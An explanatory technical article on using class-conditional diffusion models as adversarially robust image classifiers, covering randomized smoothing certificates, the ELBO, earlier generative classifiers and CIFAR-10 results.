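# Diffusion models used directly as certifiably robust classifiers

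## Certified radii, randomized smoothing and diffusion models

A diffusion classifier is an image classifier made from a class-conditional diffusion model, a neural network that takes a noisy image and a class label and estimates the clean image. People mostly use these networks to generate images, but can also use them to classify existing ones. To do so, one adds noise to the image, runs the network once with each candidate label, and picks the label whose estimate is closest to the original. In 2023 researchers found that these classifiers were unusually hard to fool with small, malicious changes to the input. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) then proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that changes below a certain size cannot fool them.

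Diffusion classifiers get their strongest robustness guarantees by combining randomized smoothing, which turns a classifier's answers on noisy copies of an image into a guarantee, with the likelihood bound that every diffusion model has. The two methods are compatible because both use Gaussian noise.

### Measured and proven robustness

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where x is an image that a classifier labels correctly and δ is a small change chosen to make the classifier mislabel the result. The size of δ is its L2 norm, the Euclidean length over all pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel value by all 255 steps of its range, or a thousand of them by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Against perturbations of norm 0.5, modern classifiers without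 a defence often have close to 0% accuracy, according to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022).

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack, so it depends on how good the attack is. Many defences looked strong until someone wrote a better attack, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still describes empirical defences as often unreliable. Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within distance R of the image. For a given classifier and radius, the true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy, which a sharper proof can raise, and robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower.

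Properties of large neural networks are hard to prove. Exact verification works only on networks of moderate size. Another approach bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, but this bound tends to be very loose for expressive networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require analyzing the network's internals.

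### The smoothing certificate

Take any classifier f and call it the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g labels an image x with whichever class f returns most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise is independent for every pixel value, has standard deviation σ, and is large compared with the perturbations at issue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector therefore has length 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, which is large enough to mask a malicious change of length 0.5.

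Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class, A, on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose we know only that f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ, which can reduce the share of votes for A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart, implies that this share falls furthest when f splits the space of images along a plane perpendicular to δ, with A on one side and B on the other. The share of A votes after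 the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and no other f with the same pA gives a lower share. Class A therefore keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which is equivalent to ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, and all other votes going to one rival, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.5 cuts the majority from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 cuts it to an even split. In 2019, Salman and colleagues derived the same radius from a limit on how fast Φ⁻¹(pA) can change as the image changes, which is at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In this example, Φ⁻¹(pA) starts at 1.28 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it reaches zero only at a distance of at least 0.64.

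The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the base classifier can be a network of any size and can even be random, which matters for a method that scores labels by drawing noise. If only the vote shares are known, no larger radius is provable, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary could produce the same shares, and its smoothed prediction could change just beyond that radius. But a real f may be much more robust than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the true radius is infinite while the certified one is arbitrarily close to zero.

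### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess which class is A. They then draw a new set of N copies, usually 100,000, and count how many of them f assigns to that class. Reusing the first set would tend to inflate the estimate, because the class may have been the most frequent there partly by chance.

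The Clopper-Pearson method turns the count into a lower bound on pA. Given k votes for A out of N, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes is exactly α. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, so for any image there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g is not constant. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The correction is small when N is large. At σ = 0.5, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a radius of 0.63, close to the 0.64 for pA = 0.9, while 900 out of 1,000 give about 0.56.

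The runner-up gets simpler treatment. Estimating pB separately, while also having to find out which class is A, complicates the statistics, so the usual choice is pB = 1 − pA. This is always safe, because no rival can have more than all the remaining votes, and it reduces the formula to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes A does not get tend to go to a single rival, so the simplified formula reduces the radius only a little on most images. The reduction can be large on others. If A has 60% of the votes and four rivals have 10% each, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ.

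Sampling also limits R. Suppose all N votes go to A. This happens with probability p^N, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p is α^(1/N), which is below 1 however easy the image is to classify. The largest certifiable radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With α = 0.001, this gives the following values.

| Votes N, all for one class | Lower bound on pA | Largest R at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1.0 |
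| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Taking a hundred times as many votes raises the largest certifiable radius by about half. Reaching 4σ takes some 220,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues round this to 10⁵). In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve slopes gently and then drops straight to zero at the largest certifiable radius. Each vote requires one run of the base classifier, so a slow classifier means either a long wait or a low limit on the radius. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image and 0.15 seconds to label one from 100 votes.

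A larger σ raises every number in the table, but it also hides more of the image under noise, which lowers pA. Small σ therefore gives better accuracy at small radii and large σ at large ones. Sun and colleagues found that the σ yielding the largest radius varies substantially from one CIFAR-10 image to the next, and built a smoothing scheme that chooses σ for each input. The more common practice is to run the whole test set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result for each radius.

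### Diffusion models and their likelihood bound

A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys images. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, x₀ is a clean image and

x_t = x₀ + σ_t ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I),

is the same image at step t, where the noise level σ_t grows with t until, at the last step T, almost nothing of the image is left. This is exactly how randomized smoothing makes its noisy copies: a copy with noise level σ is x_t at the step where σ_t = σ. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, using x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε, but dividing by √α_t brings back the first form with σ_t² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. A noise level of 0.5, for instance, corresponds to α_t = 0.8.

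The denoiser is a network h(x_t, σ_t) that estimates the clean image x₀ from the noisy image x_t. It is trained by adding noise of a chosen level to a clean image and adjusting the network to reduce the squared distance between its output and the clean image. In practice most networks estimate the noise instead, and the image is recovered by subtraction. The output that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how likely each is given x_t. This average is sharp at low noise, where only near-copies of the original are likely, and blurry at high noise, where many different images are.

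To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. The step from σ_{t+1} to σ_t moves to the weighted average

[(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}) + σ²_t x_{t+1}] / σ²_{t+1}

and adds a little fresh noise. Going from noise level 1.0 to 0.9, the denoiser's estimate gets a weight of 0.19 and the current noisy image 0.81.

A class-conditional model also takes the label y as input, so its denoiser is h(x_t, σ_t, y). Trained on labelled images, the denoiser averages only over clean images of class y. Given a noisy photograph of a cat, its output should be closer to the original under the label "cat" than under the label "truck". The diffusion classifier uses this difference to classify images.

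The link between denoising error and probability is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A diffusion model implies a probability density p(x₀|y) for any image x₀ under any label y, but to compute it one would have to add up every path by which the generating process could arrive at x₀. The ELBO is a quantity that one can compute and that never exceeds log p(x₀|y). Its derivation replaces the sum over all paths with an average over the paths that the noising process would produce from x₀, and a standard inequality (Jensen's) guarantees that the result is too low and never too high. What remains is a comparison at each step between two Gaussian distributions: the model's step from x_{t+1} to x_t, and the step that someone who already had x₀ would take. The second is the same weighted average as above with the true x₀ in the place of h. Their variances agree, so they differ only in their means,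 and the penalty for the step is

½ (1/σ²_t − 1/σ²_{t+1}) ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − x₀‖².

The whole bound is therefore a weighted sum of denoising errors. Chen and colleagues write it as

log p(x₀|y) ≥ −Σ_t E_ε[ w_t ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x₀‖² ] + C, with w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ³_{t+1},

where C is a constant and the weight is what the factor in front of the squared error becomes when neighbouring noise levels are close together. Without y the same formula bounds log p(x₀), the likelihood of the image under no particular class. The cube in the denominator tilts the sum towards low noise. For steps of equal width, a squared error at σ = 0.1 counts a thousand times as much as the same error at σ = 1, though errors at low noise are also much smaller, since there is less to guess.

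The ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the gap may be larger for one class than for another, so the class with the highest ELBO need not be the most likely one. The derivation does not rule this out. Chen and colleagues use the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood and rely on the accuracy of the resulting classifier to justify the substitution. A poor bound would reduce the number of correct votes, and therefore accuracy or the certified radius, but any radius obtained would still be valid because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier.

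### Getting a label from a noisy copy

Smoothing requires only that its base classifier label noisy images well, but ordinary classifiers do not. In thousands of dimensions, a Gaussian has almost none of its mass near its centre. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 therefore all lie about 14 units from the original, and their distribution has almost no overlap with that of the clean photographs on which a standard network trains. The certificate remains valid for such a network, but its predictions on the noisy copies disagree so much that the certified radii are small or zero. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images, with a separate network for each σ.

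The alternative is to denoise each noisy copy before classifying it. Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020 with specially trained denoisers, and Carlini and colleagues replaced those with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. For each noisy copy, their method finds the step t at which the diffusion model's noise level equals σ, rescales the copy if the model requires it, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to a standard pretrained classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Their models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so they halve the radius at the end. They prefer a single pass to the full step-by-step process because each step adds noise and the model then fills in new detail, which sometimes turns the picture into something else. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns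 to using several steps and takes advantage of the randomness. It runs a ten-step reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy, classifies all 40 results, and takes their majority as that copy's single vote.

Xiao and colleagues show that an exact reverse process started from a noisy image x′ returns a clean image x with probability proportional to p(x) exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), so likely images near x′ come up most often. DensePure samples from this distribution. The single pass approximates its mean, as *DiffSmooth* (2023), another denoise-then-classify method, also argues. When two classes are both plausible, the mean can be a blend that belongs to neither, whereas samples can be classified separately and put to a vote. This takes 400 network evaluations per noisy copy, and Xiao and colleagues list the running time as a limitation.

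Carlini and colleagues investigated why a diffusion model, which is built to generate images, can beat a purpose-made denoiser. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured a standard classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with the model trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with the model trained on the full range, so training at other noise levels evidently helps at this one.

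Denoising cannot give the classifier perfectly clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows why for a single denoising pass. If x is the original image, ε the true noise and ε̂ the network's estimate of it, the denoised image equals x + σ(ε − ε̂), so any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, measured both by Euclidean distance and by perceptual similarity. The classifier has not trained on noisy images or on these imperfectly denoised ones. One can retrain it on denoised images, as Carlini and colleagues did in some experiments and Hedayatnia and colleagues do with deliberately unfavourable noise.

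Chen and colleagues instead drop the separate classifier, since it limits how well the pipeline can do, and have the diffusion model assign the label itself. Noisy copies remain a problem because the ELBO above scores clean images, so a diffusion classifier that relies on it is as poorly suited to noisy copies as an ordinary network.

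## 2018 to 2023: from early generative classifiers to the diffusion classifier

The idea of classifying with a generative model is older than diffusion models. An ordinary image classifier is discriminative, meaning it estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), how likely the image x is among images of class y, and picks the label with the highest value. The best-known example, naive Bayes, treats the pixel values within a class as independent of each other and does badly on photographs. From 2018 on, researchers replaced it with deep generative networks, largely hoping to build classifiers that adversarial examples could not fool.

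### Why modelling the image might help

A discriminative network can use any feature that separates the classes in its training data and ignore the rest, so an attacker only has to alter that feature. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole image. To turn a "cat" into a "truck", an attacker has to make the image more likely as a truck than as a cat, which would presumably take a visible change.

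Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, linked the expected robustness of generative classifiers to the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that adversarial examples lie away from the thin region of pixel space where real images lie. If so, a good generative model should give an adversarial example a low likelihood under the wrong label, and a classifier could also reject images that are unlikely under every label. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had another reason for classifying with a generative model directly. Several defences of the time used a generative model to pull an image back towards natural images, but then passed it to an ordinary classifier that was as easy to fool as before. Chen and colleagues later raised a similar objection to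 denoise-then-classify defences.

### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, Schott and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code z and a decoder G turns codes back into images. To classify an image, their method searches for the code from which each digit's decoder can best redraw it. The score for class y is

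ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −KL(z) − ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2s² ],

where KL(z) is a penalty for unusual codes and s is a fixed noise level assumed for the decoder's output. Apart from a constant, this is close to an ELBO. The search starts from the best of 8,000 random codes and continues with 50 gradient steps. The encoder would be much faster, but it is itself a network that an attacker could fool, so they use it only in training. They call the method analysis by synthesis.

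Schott and colleagues' classifier labelled 99.0% of clean digits correctly. They tested it with a large set of attacks and kept the most successful one for each image. For perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 35% for the leading adversarially trained network and 8% for an undefended one. Many of the successful adversarial examples looked to people like something between two digits. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, the model's accuracy was only 8%, although a variant that first rounds each pixel to black or white kept 77%.

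Schott and colleagues also derived lower bounds on the L2 perturbation needed to change the label, which makes their model an early case of a generative classifier with a proven radius. The argument uses the fact that the score is mostly a squared distance. Let d_y be the distance from x to the best drawing by the correct class and d_c the distance to the best drawing by a rival. Moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖. If we leave out the penalty on codes, the label therefore cannot change while d_y + ‖δ‖ < d_c − ‖δ‖, or

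‖δ‖ < (d_c − d_y)/2.

If the nearest "7" is at distance 3 and the nearest drawing of any other digit is at distance 5, the radius is 1. With the penalties included, the bound averaged 0.690 over the MNIST test set. An earlier guarantee for a network of similar accuracy averaged 0.48.

The proof needs the true smallest distance d_c, but a search gives only an upper bound on it. If the search misses a closer drawing, the calculated radius is too large. Schott and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions, and repeated searches gave nearly the same average. But their calculated radius has no known failure rate, whereas a randomized smoothing certificate has a known rate of 0.1%.

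### The trouble with photographs

None of this carried over easily to colour photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, analysis by synthesis had an accuracy of only 54%.

Li and colleagues also built their classifiers from variational autoencoders, but they added the label as an input and replaced the long search with an estimate of p(x, y) from ten sampled codes per class. On a version of CIFAR-10 reduced to airplanes and frogs, these classifiers labelled more than 90% of clean images correctly. A standard gradient-based attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 left 67% to 84% of the initially correct labels unchanged, depending on how the model linked image, code and label.

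A high figure of this kind can be misleading if the defence only makes gradients useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. Li and colleagues checked for it with attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients. These attacks did worse than the gradient-based ones, but would be expected to do better if masking explained the result. However, clean accuracy on all ten classes was below 50%. Li and colleagues raised it to about 90% by applying the generative model to the internal features of a pretrained discriminative network instead of the pixels, which brings back part of what the generative approach was meant to avoid.

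Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explained why a good model of images can be a poor classifier. Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for predicting pixel values, and the label helps very little with that. With C classes, ignoring the label lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most log C. For CIFAR-10 this is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per image, while even a good generative model needs about 3 bits for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or more than 9,000 bits in total. Ignoring the label therefore worsens the training objective by less than 0.05%, but the model can then only guess the class.

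The same arithmetic makes it hard to detect a wrong label from the likelihood. With ten classes, a log-likelihood about 14 higher (in natural logarithms) for one class than for every other is enough for 99.999% confidence. But an image's log-likelihood is in the thousands and varies from one image to the next by far more than 14. The likelihood of an image paired with a wrong label therefore isn't unusually low, even when the model assigns that label almost no probability.

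Fetaya and colleagues tested flow models, invertible networks that compute p(x|y) exactly. Plain likelihood training gave 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Changes aimed at classification raised this to 84.0% but slightly worsened the likelihood.

They also proved that a close fit to the data does not guarantee robustness. Their counterexample has two classes of points in d-dimensional space:

- Class 0 has a small share of its points inside a ball of radius 1 and the rest in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ.
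- Class 1 has a much smaller share inside the ball and the rest far outside, between radius 2 and radius 3.

The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball of radius 1 + Δ. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of that ball is in the outer shell, so the model is almost right. But it puts only a fraction 1/(1 + Δ)^d of class 0 inside the inner ball, which for d = 3,072 and Δ = 0.01 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. It therefore assigns the inner ball to class 1, although most of the points there belong to class 0. An attacker can take almost any class 0 point from the shell, move it inwards by at most Δ, and get a confident wrong label. The likelihood rises as the point moves inwards, so a filter that rejects unlikely inputs does not stop the attack.

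Fetaya and colleagues concluded that no general guarantee is possible for conditional generative models. This is compatible with the 2024 certificates, which hold regardless of how well the diffusion model fits the data.

### Closing the accuracy gap

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from a discriminative network. Such a network outputs one number f_y(x) per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

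p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x).

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) uses this freedom to represent how likely the image x is. It defines p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z, where f_y(x) is the logit for label y and Z is an unknown constant. Summing over the labels gives p(x), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) recovers the softmax because Z cancels. Grathwohl and colleagues trained the network with the usual classification loss plus a term that raises p(x) for real images and lowers it for images sampled from the model.

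JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same family. Most of the difference came from leaving out batch normalization, a standard training aid. Removing it from the ordinary network raised that network's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. When Grathwohl and colleagues instead trained the model through p(x|y), accuracy fell to 30.1%. Each class then has its own unknown constant, and likelihoods cannot be compared across classes without those constants.

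*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts JEM as a generative classifier because JEM models images and labels jointly. This is debatable, since JEM's label comes from an ordinary softmax.

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) came close to the accuracy of discriminative classifiers with a model that compares p(x|y) across labels. A score-based model is a diffusion model in continuous time. Its network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. In the denoiser's notation, the score is (h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_t)/σ_t². Zimmermann and colleagues used a single network with the label as an extra input, because training one network per class was unstable and led to overfitting.

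They calculated the likelihood with the deterministic counterpart of the noising process, a differential equation that maps each image along a smooth path to a noise vector. The density of that vector is easy to compute, and adding up how much the equation stretches or compresses space along the path converts it into log p(x|y). Apart from numerical error, the result is the model's likelihood, not a lower bound on it.

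| Model | Source | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bits per pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One autoencoder per class | Schott and colleagues | 54% (preliminary) | – |
| Autoencoder with label input | Li and colleagues | below 50% | – |
| PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels one after another | Li and colleagues | 72.4% | – |
| Flow model, likelihood training | Fetaya and colleagues | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow model, adapted for classification | Fetaya and colleagues | 84.0% | 3.53 |
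| JEM | Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.9% | – |
| Score-based classifier | Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.04% | 3.11 |
| Ordinary Wide ResNet, for comparison | Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.42% | – |

Fewer bits mean a better model of the images, so the score-based classifier improved on the flow models in both likelihood and accuracy. Earlier results had suggested that gaining accuracy required giving up some likelihood.

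People had hoped that the more accurate score-based classifier would also be more robust, but it mislabelled every attacked image. Fetaya and colleagues had found that their flow model assigned a higher likelihood to a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs than to either photograph, which would give an attacker an easy route from one class to the other. The score-based model assigned such blends a lower likelihood and was still easy to fool, which ruled this out as the explanation for the weakness of earlier models. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance, on which the MNIST results relied, may be a useful measure of similarity between digits but a poor one between photographs.

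### Deriving the diffusion classifier

The diffusion classifier replaces the exact likelihood with the ELBO. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, a paper that had circulated since 2023, derive it in a few steps. Start with Bayes' theorem for K classes:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x|k) p(k).

If all classes are equally common, p(y) = 1/K for every y, and the prior cancels:

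p(y|x) = p(x|y) / Σ_k p(x|k).

For classes of unequal size, one keeps the prior by adding log p(y) to the score of class y. Now write e_y(x) for the weighted denoising error under label y,

e_y(x) = Σ_t E_ε[ w_t ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖² ],

so that the ELBO is −e_y(x) + C. Putting this in place of log p(x|y) gives

p(y|x) ≈ exp(−e_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(−e_k(x)).

The constant C cancels because it is the same for every class, a condition that the version of JEM with 30.1% accuracy did not meet. This leaves a softmax in which each class's logit is the negative of its denoising error, so the predicted label is the class with the smallest error.

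Chen and colleagues assume that the gap between log p(x|y) and the ELBO goes to zero for every class, but even a large gap would cancel, just as C does, if it were equal across classes. Only a gap that varies between classes can change the prediction. By Fetaya and colleagues' arithmetic, the likelihoods of an image under two labels may differ by ten or twenty out of several thousand, so a gap that varies by half a percent of the total could reverse their order.

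If a network predicts the noise ε instead of the clean image, the squared error in the noise equals ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖² / σ_t². The two versions therefore give the same classifier once the weights account for the factor 1/σ_t².

In practice, the diffusion classifier estimates the expectation by sampling. With ten classes and one noisy copy at each of a thousand noise levels, this takes 10,000 network evaluations per image, which makes the method slow. But it is simple because it needs neither the search over codes in analysis by synthesis nor the differential equation of the score-based classifier, and it works with an existing class-conditional diffusion model without further training.

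Two other papers proposed nearly the same construction in March 2023: *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* by Clark and Jaini. Both studied zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes for which the model had no labelled training examples. A text-to-image model takes a written description instead of a class number, so the same comparison of denoising errors works for any class that can be described in words. Chen and colleagues describe both papers as concurrent work that did not consider adversarial robustness.

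On clean CIFAR-10 images, the method is about as accurate as ordinary networks. In the later certification paper, Chen and colleagues measured 94.92% accuracy with EDM, a publicly available diffusion model. They used only 512 test images, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from the score-based classifier's 95.04%. ImageNet is much harder because it has a thousand classes and their experiments used images of only 64 × 64 pixels. Versions of the method that quickly discard unlikely classes to save time classified 54% to 59% of these images correctly.

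### Summed and averaged errors

A softmax is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, so the probabilities depend heavily on whether one sums the squared errors over the pixel values or averages them. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values and two candidate labels, and the weighted squared error per pixel value is 0.0100 under "cat" and 0.0103 under "truck" (these numbers are invented).

Summed over the image, the errors are 30.72 and 31.64. They differ by 0.92, and the softmax gives

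p(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.92)) ≈ 72%,

which leaves 28% for "truck". If we average instead, the errors differ by 0.0003 and the probabilities are about 50.01% and 49.99%.

Bayes' theorem requires the sum, because the log-likelihood of an image covers all of its pixels. Averaging over D pixel values replaces each likelihood with its D-th root, which brings the likelihood ratios between classes closer to 1. Chen and colleagues define their classifier with the average over both pixel values and noise levels, although a summary table in their appendix gives the sum.

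The choice of scale does not affect the predicted label, because dividing every error by the same positive number does not change which one is smallest. Accuracy therefore stays the same, as do the votes in randomized smoothing, which counts the base classifier's labels and ignores its confidence. The scale does matter to any method that uses the probabilities themselves, including the 2024 guarantee based on the gap between the two most probable classes.

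Averaging the errors keeps that gap small. If pixel values and network outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the weights average to 1, no averaged error can exceed 1. With two classes, the highest possible probability is therefore 73%, reached when one class has an error of 0 and the other an error of 1. With ten classes, the highest is 23%, even when the right answer is obvious.

Neither the sum nor the average necessarily gives trustworthy probabilities. The sum would if the ELBO were exact and the model perfect, but small flaws in the model add up over thousands of pixel values and can make the classifier far too confident. The average makes its confidence far too low. To correct this problem in analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues multiplied all class scores by a single factor fitted to labelled data. The same could be done here without affecting accuracy.

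### Testing the likelihood explanation

The derivation suggests that a diffusion classifier works because its denoising errors approximate log-likelihoods. If that were the whole explanation, the ELBO weights w_t should give good results. Chen and colleagues tried several sets of weights with the same EDM network and the same 512 CIFAR-10 images. In the table, σ_d is a constant describing the spread of the data, and the bell curve is a normal density over log σ.

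| Weight on the squared error at noise level σ | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Weights used to train the network: (σ² + σ_d²)/(σ²σ_d²) times the bell curve | 94.92% |
| Bell curve alone | 93.75% |
| 1/σ | 90.23% |
| (σ² + σ_d²)/(σ²σ_d²) alone | 88.67% |
| Equal weights | 85.76% |
| ELBO weights, proportional to 1/σ³ for equal steps | 44.53% |

The ELBO weights do much better than guessing, which would get 10% of the images right, but they still get more than half wrong. Every other choice does far better, including equal weights, which have no theoretical motivation here. The six-image difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the much lower accuracy in the last row could not.

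Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier should use the weights with which the network was trained, and that accuracy falls as the classifier's weights move away from them. The table fits this conclusion only roughly, because it does not measure how far each set of weights is from the training weights. A stricter test would be to train a second network with the ELBO weights and check whether those weights then worked well for classification.

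The score-based classifier comes close to that test. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their network with an objective designed to maximize likelihood, classified by likelihood, and reached 95.04%. So likelihood can work very well for classifying CIFAR-10 images when the network has been trained for it. The comparison is imperfect because they calculated the likelihood from the differential equation rather than the ELBO. Still, the 44.53% seems to reflect a mismatch between this network and these weights more than a general failure of generative classification.

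This mismatch could arise because the ELBO weights tilt steeply towards low noise. When there is hardly any noise, the network can recover the image from the pixels alone, so the label makes little difference to its output. The errors are then nearly equal for all labels, and the small differences may reflect flaws in the network or the random noise sampled more than the content of the image. The training weights also favour low noise, but less steeply, and the bell curve cuts off the extremes. This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by reporting accuracy separately for each noise level.

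### What the classifier computes

With the training weights, e_y(x) is no longer the quantity in the ELBO, so exp(−e_y(x)) no longer estimates p(x|y). The formula was derived from Bayes' theorem, but that derivation does not justify using the training weights, which work best. The classifier calculates the network's training loss on a single image under each possible label and picks the label with the lowest loss.

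Chen and colleagues give a more concrete picture by working out what an ideal denoiser would do. Take a finite set of labelled images and suppose that the network minimizes the denoising loss on this set exactly. The average of possible clean images that an ideal denoiser returns then runs over just the images x_i of class y,

h(x_t, σ_t, y) = Σ_i s_i x_i, with s_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − x_i‖² / 2σ_t²),

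where the weights s_i add up to 1. The denoising error is the squared distance between x and this average.

At low noise, a single image dominates the average, so the error is roughly the squared distance from x to its nearest neighbour in class y. At very high noise, all images of the class count almost equally, so the error is the squared distance to the class mean. The ideal diffusion classifier combines these comparisons across all noise levels, in proportions that depend on w_t. Analysis by synthesis also compares x with a reconstruction for each class, but the diffusion classifier uses a range of reconstructions, from sharp to blurred, and requires no search.

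The ideal case is a poor guide to accuracy on new images, because Chen and colleagues include the test images in the set. At low noise, the ideal denoiser can then return x itself under the correct label, with an error close to zero, while every other label produces a different image. A real network has never seen the test image and has to produce a plausible reconstruction from what it learned about other images of the class. The 94.92% on CIFAR-10 depends on this ability to generalize, which the formula for the ideal denoiser leaves out.

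## 2023: measured resistance to attack, without proof

The score-based classifier was accurate on clean images but mislabelled every attacked one, so the diffusion classifier might also be easy to fool. Chen and colleagues examined this in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They worked out how an ideal diffusion classifier would respond to an attack, then attacked a real one and found it much less robust than the ideal. Their improved version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), moves the input towards higher likelihood before classifying it.

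Their main tests limit the attacker's perturbation to either an L2 norm of 0.5 or an L∞ norm of 8/255. The L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is about three and a half times the L2 limit, so the L∞ test is usually harder.

### The ideal classifier under attack

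Subtracting the ideal denoiser's output, the weighted average Σ_i s_i x_i of the images of class y, from the input x gives Σ_i s_i (x − x_i), so the score of class y becomes

−Σ_t E_ε[ w_t ‖Σ_i s_i (x − x_i)‖² ].

A class scores well if x is close to its images. Chen and colleagues present this as a theorem about the optimal diffusion classifier and report that it has 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

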